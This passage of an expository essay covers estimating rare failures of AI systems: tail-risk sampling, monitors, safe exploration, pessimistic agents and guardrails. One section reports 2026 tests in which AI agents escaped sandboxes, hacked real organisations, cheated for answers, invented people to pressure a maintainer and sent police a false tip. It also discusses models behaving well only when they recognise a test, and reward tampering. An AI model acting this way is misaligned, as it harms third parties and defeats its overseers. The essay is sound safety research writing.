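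For larger models, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and measure the safe model by building an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. They record the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading and writing, on harmful and harmless examples. They then add the average difference to the model's activity as it writes, which makes it comply more often. To stay close to the original, they can blend the two versions or return to the safe one after the first few tokens. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply one time in ten and the safe one gives it one time in 10,000, each time the unsafe version gives it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

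They first showed that ordinary testing can miss many harmful answers. They put 313 harmful questions to five models, without trying to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

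The estimates from importance sampling generally agreed with the rates in the 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers left questions out of this comparison if all 10,000 answers were harmless. Some of their estimates were far too low to check, including one of 5 in a trillion. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers exclude only rates above 3 in 10,000, so they cannot confirm an estimate that low, and its accuracy depends entirely on the method.

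*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates, without access to a model's internal activity, how often the model writes at extreme length or repeats itself endlessly, failures that waste computing power. Its method, RareTrap, sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest replies. It then makes small changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the new reply is longer than the length that all 100 had reached. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it repeats the process.

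For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of replies started at 878 tokens in the first stage, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. About a third of the prompts in the last set then produced replies that reached the target of 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these fractions (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3) gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000. The procedure took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply that long. The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and in each one the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the margin of error of the direct count. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered.

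Like extrapolation, RareTrap depends on a score that rises gradually. It can use a reply of 8,000 tokens as a step towards one of 20,000. If replies were either short or endless, it could find an endless one only by luck.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling works only if it produces the failure at least occasionally. Wu and Hilton give an example where that is hopeless. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its input, and the failure is one particular fingerprint. Nobody could find an input that produces it, but anyone who knows how fingerprints behave can estimate its probability without searching, by treating the output as random.

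One method that Wu and Hilton tested uses a model's internal activity to estimate how often the model will produce a rare token. It splits the activity just before the output into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 real samples of each give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It did worse than importance sampling, but it can give an estimate without finding a prompt that produces the token.

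Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a more ambitious version. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs, estimates the resulting distribution of activity in the network's first layer, uses that to estimate the second layer's, and continues to the output. Suppose the model causes a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−40, which is too small to measure by testing. Safety engineers multiply the failure rates of parts in a similar way when they draw fault trees.

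This estimate assumes that the 20 features become active independently. If they always became active together, the true probability would be 1 in 100. The Alignment Research Center gives a smaller example in which a network computes the same unpredictable yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. A method that moves from layer to layer does not carry forward the fact that both results came from the same calculation, so it treats them as two coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. The researchers consider the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this reason among others, and reported that it had not yet done better than importance sampling. For now, it is more a research programme than a way to certify a model.

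### Inputs like those met in use

Every estimate so far applies only to the testers' source of inputs. RareTrap's estimates for the same tested model changed by up to a factor of a hundred when Eshra and colleagues changed the small auxiliary model that generated the random prompts. They say the numbers are for comparing models under controlled conditions and are not estimates of failure rates in use.

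Even the wording of a question can change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of their questions 25 times each, keeping the meaning. For one question to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They then used 30% of the rephrased questions to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were good. But they divided the questions at random, so almost every question in the second group had a close paraphrase in the first. Questions from users that had no such paraphrase would be a harder test.

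The most direct answer is to test a model on what people really ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, with identifying details removed. They keep the beginning of each conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and look for undesired behaviour. Using real conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

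*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in categories of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Predicting the rate itself is harder. According to a second-hand summary, The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the research used about 1.3 million conversations across several models, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, the worst by a factor of about ten. These are good results for behaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 conversations. OpenAI could also check these forecasts against actual use after release, which no one has done for the other forecasts discussed here.

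The method works less well for rare behaviour because it still relies on counting. If all 1.3 million conversations had gone to one model and none had shown a particular behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 2.3 per million for its rate. At a billion uses a day, that rate would produce 2,300 cases a day. Eshra and colleagues also note that the simulation loses resolution as events become rarer.

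Old conversations also come from people talking to an older model. Jones and colleagues expect users to try new things as models become more capable, and attackers to adapt to the defences they meet. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of one such difference in the password game. When the test set contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment set contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same mismatch reduced the error about as well as before, but this required examples of the stronger attacks.

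A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. A clean record, however long, would then show only how the model behaves in tests. The Alignment Research Center hopes that such a model would occasionally confuse tests with real use, and that a good enough method could detect even a one-in-a-trillion mistake. But it says this hope would fail if the model were waiting for one particular input that it knows will come, because testers who neither know about that input nor can construct it would leave it out of their estimate.

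### Recognising the harm

A count of failures is only as accurate as the method used to identify them. Wu and Hilton could check for an exact token. Jones and colleagues mostly checked for a fixed sentence or keyword, which misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Angell and colleagues used a second language model as a judge. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable enough system could do harm without the judge detecting it.

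A judge that misses failures weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If the judge notices only a fraction *d* of failures, the chance that a test produces a failure and the judge notices it is *p* × *d*, so the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). For 10,000 clean tests and a judge that catches one failure in ten, the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, and the 300 possible failures a day become 3,000. If the judge never catches a certain kind of failure, *d* is zero for that kind, and the tests put no upper bound on how often it happens. The testers would also need to know *d*, and they would need examples of the harm to measure it.

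The Alignment Research Center assumes a "catastrophe detector" in its argument, but says that nobody yet knows how to build one with the necessary properties. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action that a stronger one proposes. The weaker system would get more time, could question the stronger one, and would treat anything it failed to understand as possibly catastrophic. A small chance of catching each catastrophe would be enough if the estimation method could detect very small probabilities. The plan fails if the weaker system has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions and the stronger system knows which ones. Too many false alarms would also make it fail, because a harmless system might then set off the detector as often as a dangerous one.

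Writing the detector requires knowing what the harm looks like, which an agent that has never observed the harm may not know. The plant agent, for example, could not describe a rupture of the tank because its world models leave out the tank. These methods can estimate how often a known harm will occur before it has occurred once, which is a real gain over waiting for the accident, but they cannot identify new kinds of harm.

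Importance sampling and staged simulation also work by producing the failures they measure. The failures in these experiments were pieces of text, which did no damage while they stayed in the laboratory. Schwarzer and Niekum chose to study extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during testing. Using Angell and colleagues' method on an agent that controls a real plant would mean building a version of the agent that was more willing to open valve B.

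## Why not go looking for the harm?

An agent that keeps valve B shut may be giving up a lot. Suppose it will have 10,000 chances to open the valve, gaining 1 unit each time if the valve is safe, and it estimates a 1% chance that the first opening will rupture the tank and lose 1,000 units. Opening B once then carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units. If nothing goes wrong, the agent can keep opening the valve, so the expected gain is 0.99 × 10,000, or 9,900 units. On these figures, the agent should open B straight away.

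The agent should do so even if a rupture is far more likely than not. With a 90% chance of a rupture, the expected loss is 900 units and the expected gain is 1,000. If the chance were 1%, the agent would refrain only if the loss from a rupture exceeded 990,000 units. Including the plant's lost output would still leave the loss far below that figure. If a rupture also ended 10,000 units of income from valve A, the total loss would be 11,000.

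The decision therefore depends on the 1,000 units, which is only the penalty a designer assigned to a ruptured tank. To keep the agent away from B, that penalty has to rise with the number of openings the agent plans for. For a million openings, it would have to exceed 99 million units. A designer who chose a sensible penalty for a short trial, and then let the agent plan for a longer one, would make the agent reckless without changing anything else. An infinite penalty would not help, because valve A presumably has some tiny chance of causing a rupture too, so the agent would open nothing.

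### Methods that count on a second chance

The usual exploration methods do not make this calculation. Suppose an agent acts at random 1% of the time, and half of its random actions open B. It has an even chance of opening B within 139 steps, and over 10,000 steps it would open B about 50 times. If the first opening ruptured the tank, the agent would keep opening B at the same rate, much as the Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues kept causing catastrophes. An optimistic agent assumes an untried action is good until it tries it, so it has to try every action at least once. In a plant with 200 untried valves, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a rupture, it would have an 87% chance of causing at least one.

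Both methods rely on the usual assumption that errors are recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, warn that this is riskier than many simplifying assumptions, which do little damage when false. For example, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for recoverable errors may fail completely because it ignores the errors that matter, those it can't recover from.

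An agent that explores less often has fewer accidents, but it may then fail to learn. Suppose it explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, and some feature of the environment appears only at intervals that keep doubling. The agent's exploration may well stop coinciding with the feature before the agent has learned anything about it. Cohen and colleagues prove that better methods cannot remove this conflict between learning and safety.

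### An agent that has to try everything

The analysis concerns an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and can never start over. It might be in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. At any moment, the agent's *value* is the average reward it can expect from then on, usually with nearer rewards counting for more. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every one of these environments, its value converges to the best value still available. A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall approach zero over time, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

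The words "still available" make this a lenient standard. An agent in a trap counts as optimal because nothing better is available from there, as with the agent in Hell. A stricter standard requires low regret compared with a policy that avoided the trap. Researchers already knew that agents built to meet the stricter standard in recoverable environments fall into traps when placed in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues show that the lenient standard is dangerous too.

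Their theorem applies to any event. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in the full sense, then with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. Losing access means that, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is eventually destroyed or it reaches a position from which it could not destroy itself if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm.

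The proof uses the same device as Heaven or Hell. Suppose the agent has opened a valve five times, earned little, and stopped for good. Now imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly so far, but in which a sixth opening would bring the maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate that world, so the agent's guarantee of doing well covers it. An agent that never opened the valve again would fall short of the best available value there for ever. Because the agent can't tell which world it is in, an agent with the guarantee must open the valve a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on without end.

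The argument covers any sequence of actions that a computer could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. So if the agent keeps having opportunities to do something with at least a 1% chance of destroying it, it will keep taking some of them. At a 1% risk per attempt, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and that chance shrinks towards zero as the attempts continue.

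This works only if the imagined world is better than the real one, so Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the real environment yields close to the maximum reward forever. They call this the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that had reached such a heaven could stop exploring without missing anything better. The asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed so far would keep exploring even then, so the assumption matters less than it might seem.

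One of those agents uses Thompson sampling. It picks one of its world models at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and acts for a while as if that model were true. If it gave a probability of 99% to the model in which valve B is harmless, it would probably open B at the first opportunity. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore by choosing the actions they expect to learn the most from, and opening an untried valve is likely to be one of them.

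### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what happens in the limit and puts no bound on when the event happens, so an agent could run for a century and be switched off before anything went wrong. For agents that meet only the weaker standard, the conclusion is weaker too. Either the event happens, or the agent stops having regular opportunities to cause it.

Losing access to an event can be good. A welder who seals valve B makes the tank's rupture inaccessible, which the plant's owners would welcome. But the result is discouraging when the event is destruction in general, because an agent would have to lose access to every means of destruction at once.

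The theorem also applies only to agents with the guarantee. A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward need not have it, and Cohen and colleagues give an example of one that stops exploring. The agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2, or try another that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. It starts with a 50% probability that the date never comes, and it weights each step's reward at 90% of the one before. At the start, trying the other action and returning to the safe one if it gives 0 has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying, so exploring is better. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to about 99%. The expected value of another attempt is then at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on.

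Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour, given what the alternative leads to. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something wonderful. Engineers have good reasons to rule out a world in which the sixth opening of a valve brings bliss. But an agent that rules it out is using prior knowledge, and an agent guaranteed to succeed everywhere must do without such knowledge.

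No system in commercial use is guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem does not imply that learning machines will destroy themselves. In practice, it means that designers should not want such a guarantee. An agent can still explore by moving outwards in small steps from what it knows to be safe, but somebody has to tell it where to start.

### Letting a mentor explore

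Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor need not be an expert at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the accident they are worried about.

Mentee starts with one prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if it handed control to the mentor for one step, for two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it follows the policy it currently believes is best.

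Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the long run, assuming that the mentor's real policy is among those Mentee considers and that rewards far enough in the future count for almost nothing. First, the probability that Mentee hands over to the mentor falls to zero, because its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty and so it has only a finite amount to learn. Second, Mentee comes to do at least as well as the mentor. It eventually predicts correctly what would follow from the mentor's policy and from its own, so it would change course if its own were earning less. An agent that always deferred would match the mentor too, but it would take up the mentor's time for ever and could never do better.

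The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares containing walls, traps and dispensers that gave 1 unit of reward three times in four. Each square had a one-in-five chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 units at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

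This was a small test, in which all the agents could plan only six moves ahead. It was also a favourable one, since the mentor knew where every trap was.

Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it is safe overall, because it may still cause a disaster while doing what it thinks is best. Suppose the mentor is an engineer who never opens valve B. After learning all it can from watching her, Mentee may still assign a 1% probability to a rupture and have 10,000 openings ahead of it. It then calculates that opening B once to see what happens has the highest expected reward, so it does not class this as exploration. The engineer might be able to stop it if she saw the danger, and Cohen and colleagues say that blocking dangerous actions is the better method when the mentor can recognise them. But she may not know whether opening B is dangerous, because she may have left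 it alone only because no procedure called for it.

They end with a comparison to childhood. Parents arrange their children's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable, such as ones that break an arm rather than a neck. People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour try to do something similar by running the system in a "sandbox", a closed-off computing environment. If the isolation holds, the system can behave dangerously without hurting anybody, so its errors are recoverable and exploration is safe. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers found that the isolation had failed or had not been in place.

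### Tests that reached real systems

Most of these tests measured skill at hacking. In a typical one, called a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards used in released models to measure the model's maximum ability.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such tests, which the company ran in July on several models, mainly an unreleased research model. The agents bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. At Hugging Face, they obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset.

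The agents were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents had set up an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right flag, obtained by cheating, but carried on because they expected the grading program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

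OpenAI had some warning before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. The break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs.

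Afterwards, OpenAI restricted access to the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs and strengthened the isolation of its sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI checked retrospectively and found that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask when a task turns out to be impossible.

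The incident led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

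The three Claude models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, worked out that it had reached a real company and continued anyway, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before it was removed. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that everything around it was staged. The third, an unreleased research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three unplanned cases.

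Anthropic halted its cyber tests the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic has promised closer monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on the firms it works with. In a later assessment, it counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and reported that a much wider search had found no others as serious.

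The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, connected its test to the internet deliberately. Its August *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of resulting harm.

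Some of the runs had faulty instructions, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this is the full explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is adding live monitoring and tests to confirm that each task is solvable, and it now requires a positive reason for giving a model internet access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examined these runs on 23 October, alongside a new report from AISI. Anthropic replayed the worst run from its transcript, changing details to see what would have altered the outcome. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo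 de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, cut that rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real.

These percentages come from one moment in one run, so they are little evidence of how often the model would attack in general. They are some evidence that a warning works far better before the first step than after it. The replays also let researchers observe a harmful act repeatedly without involving another maintainer, but only because the first attempt had happened.

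Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three later events, in October, in which agents that another organisation was testing probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that a Claude model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that by November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed an error in setting up the isolation, which he said took less than a day to fix.

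The testers had also encountered a harm they had not observed before. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone because the need for that instruction had not been clear. At Anthropic, a modest check of past runs would probably have been reassuring. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had roughly a 96% chance of containing none of them.

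### Would it be worse not to test?

Testers reply that the danger exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Anthropic says it tests a model before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. AISI wants to uncover dangerous behaviour while few people have access to the model, and OpenAI uses its test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model did something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a test of 5,000 runs would produce about five cases. After release, a million runs a day would produce about 1,000 cases a day.

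The argument for testing is better than the one for opening valve B. Learning from B directly means risking the whole tank, whereas a test might reveal the same tendency with much less damage. But the argument works only if the test does less harm than actual use would, and if somebody acts on the results.

The developers did act by changing their procedures, but it is less clear whether the harm was reliably smaller. AISI concedes that several cases came close to being worse, and that alert people, rather than any technical barrier, prevented the worst outcomes. Some of the danger came from the testing conditions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

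The testers had a reason to remove the safeguards. A safeguard can fail, or a thief can take a model without it, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Testers would learn little about those situations with the safeguards on. But a tester who removes a safeguard has to guard against the same harm in some other way, and in these tests nobody had fully done so.

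More realistic simulations can reveal more about real attacks, but they also make it harder for a model to notice that it has begun one. Bloomberg reports that Lahav and AISI, among others, have argued that the best test of some models' hacking skill may involve controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. In a crude simulation, a model may fail for reasons that would not hold it back elsewhere. But Anthropic points out that good simulations contain realistic targets, so a model can't conclude from a realistic target that it has left the simulation.

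### Harmless stand-ins

A common compromise is to test something that resembles the dangerous act but cannot do the damage. The flag in a hacking challenge, for example, stands in for a secret but is worth nothing. At the plant, an engineer could send dyed water through valve B at a tenth of the normal pressure. If the dye turned up in the tank, she would know where the pipe led, but not whether the tank could withstand full pressure.

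Biologists face the same limit when they ask whether language models could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so in a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Of the novices with help from a language model, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

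The trial measured what people did at the bench, which is much closer to the question than a written quiz about biology. Random assignment also means that a difference in talent between the groups could arise only by chance. The models gave no visible advantage, which is reassuring on its face, but the success rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. Given the margin of error, the success rate with a model could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower to about 6 points higher. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

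The models also dated from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The trial doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help, or a novice with more time. Even with a large and clear result, researchers would still have to infer from harmless tasks how much a model helps with dangerous work. Success at the tasks would overstate the danger if the real work has a difficult stage that they lack, and failure would understate it if a model helps more with the dangerous stage than with its substitute. Experts can judge how closely the tasks match the dangerous work, but the trial provides no way to check their judgement.

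People also can't simulate a danger that nobody has thought of. AISI designed its challenge around a simulated network of machines and did not anticipate that an agent would try to complete it by deceiving a stranger outside the simulation.

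## Can an agent guard against dangers it cannot name?

Nobody can write a rule against a danger that nobody has thought of, but an agent can be wary of an action simply because it is untried. A decision rule called pessimism is one way to build in this wariness. The agent keeps several world models that fit its data and judges each action by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages the predictions instead, so an improbable model has little influence unless the loss it predicts is enormous.

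### Three models of one valve

Suppose the plant has a new valve, C, and the agent has three world models that disagree about whether opening it will cause harm.

| World model | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The last column adds up to the average prediction, a 1.1% chance of harm. A pessimistic agent might instead take the most probable models until they cover 95% of the posterior, and assume the worst of those. Model 1 covers only 90%, so the agent would also keep model 2 and plan for a 2% chance of harm. If it had to cover 99.5%, it would need all three models and plan for a 90% chance. Another method selects the model with the largest product of posterior and harm, which is also model 3.

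These differences can change what the agent does. If a safe opening gained 1 unit and a harmful one lost 60, the averaging agent would expect to gain 0.34 units from opening C, so it would open it. The agent that covers 95% would expect to lose 0.22 units under model 2, and the one that covers 99.5% would expect to lose 53.9 under model 3, so both would leave C shut. All three agents have the same evidence and differ only in how improbable a model must be before they ignore it.

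### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) turns this rule into a complete agent. At each step, the agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It calculates each policy's expected reward under every selected model, then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. The designer chooses β, and a higher β makes the agent consider more models and act more cautiously.

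The agent compares rewards, not probabilities of harm, so the designer's penalty for a ruptured tank can affect its choice. That penalty was too small to keep an agent with many planned openings away from valve B, and keeping more models would not help if they all used the same penalty. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by giving the agent a very large set of models, including some in which its reward stops for good. Rewards in their setting range from 0 to 1, so earning nothing forever is the worst possible result, however far ahead the agent plans.

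The main safety result depends on models that match the true world model except that, after some particular event, such as the first opening of valve B, the reward is zero forever. Until the event happens, such a model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can shift probability from one to the other. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the altered model among those it considers. Any policy that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks a different policy. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks its mentor to act.

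The altered model contains no tank and no explanation of why the reward would stop. The agent can still avoid rupturing the tank without any concept of a rupture, as long as its set of models includes an altered version for the right event. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory. Checking whether an event has happened usually takes little extra computation, so the altered model falls within the same limits as the original.

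Let *w* be the prior probability of the true model and *c* the altered model's prior as a fraction of *w*. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

If *w* is 10% and *c* is one in a thousand, β has to be 99.9999% to bring this limit to 1%. At a β of 99.5%, the formula gives 50, which is no limit, because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that the agent gathers evidence for the true model before it takes over. If that raised the true model's weight to 90%, a β of about 99.999% would be enough for the 1% limit.

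The theorem shows that a high enough β exists for each event, but finding it requires knowing *c*, which differs between events. Designers who could not describe the danger would not know its *c* either. They could set β extremely high to be safe, but this would make the agent more cautious about everything else.

That caution also extends to good events, because the theorem covers anything unprecedented. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to open valve B, whether or not B is dangerous. If the mentor opens B and the plant keeps running, the agent can rule out the model in which any opening of B ends all reward. But if nobody has opened B at high pressure, the agent will still have a model in which doing that ends all reward.

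### What the mentor adds

A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it needs another way to learn that new things are safe. At each step, Cohen and Hutter's agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It then estimates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. For example, if the agent's worst-case value is 0.60, the mentor's estimated value is 0.75 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent lets the mentor choose with a probability of 7.5%.

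Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. Mentee has similar guarantees, but it might open valve B even if its mentor, an engineer, never did. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave B alone. The engineer would only have to avoid causing the accident herself; she would not have to recognise the danger or intervene.

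A later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), applies pessimism to imitation. Developers often train an agent to earn reward while penalising it for straying from a trusted person's policy. If they have only an imitation of that policy, the imitation may give some probability to an action the person would never take, because it has not ruled the action out. The agent can then take that action with little penalty. A pessimistic imitator gives each action a probability that is, with high confidence, no higher than the person's, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. The paper describes this as following the rule "Don't do anything I might never do", instead of avoiding only what the imitator knows the person would never do.

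Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward. In one world model, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is how satisfied the operator is. Both models fit the agent's observations as long as the operator types honestly. A Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would expect a low reward from doing so, because the second model predicts an unhappy operator. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and advise readers to demand more rigour from such reassurances.

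### A limit on the probability of harm

Cohen and Hutter build caution into the agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put it in a separate guardrail, a program that rejects any action an agent proposes if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Acting on the committee's most alarming prediction would be safe, because the true risk could not exceed it. A majority vote could go wrong if the correct member were in the minority.

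The guardrail also weighs each theory by its plausibility. For each proposed action, it can select the world model with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the probability of harm this model predicts is at least as high as the true probability. In the valve C example, the guardrail would select model 3 and treat the risk as 90%.

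The theorem holds because, with enough independent data, the true model ends up with a larger posterior than any other. A rival can then have a larger product only by predicting more harm, so the guardrail selects either the true model or one that predicts more harm. With less data, the guardrail can underestimate the risk. Suppose that only models 1 and 2 existed and that model 1 gave a 1% chance of harm. Its product would be 0.009, against 0.0018 for model 2, so the guardrail would use 1% even if model 2 were true and the real risk were 2%. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

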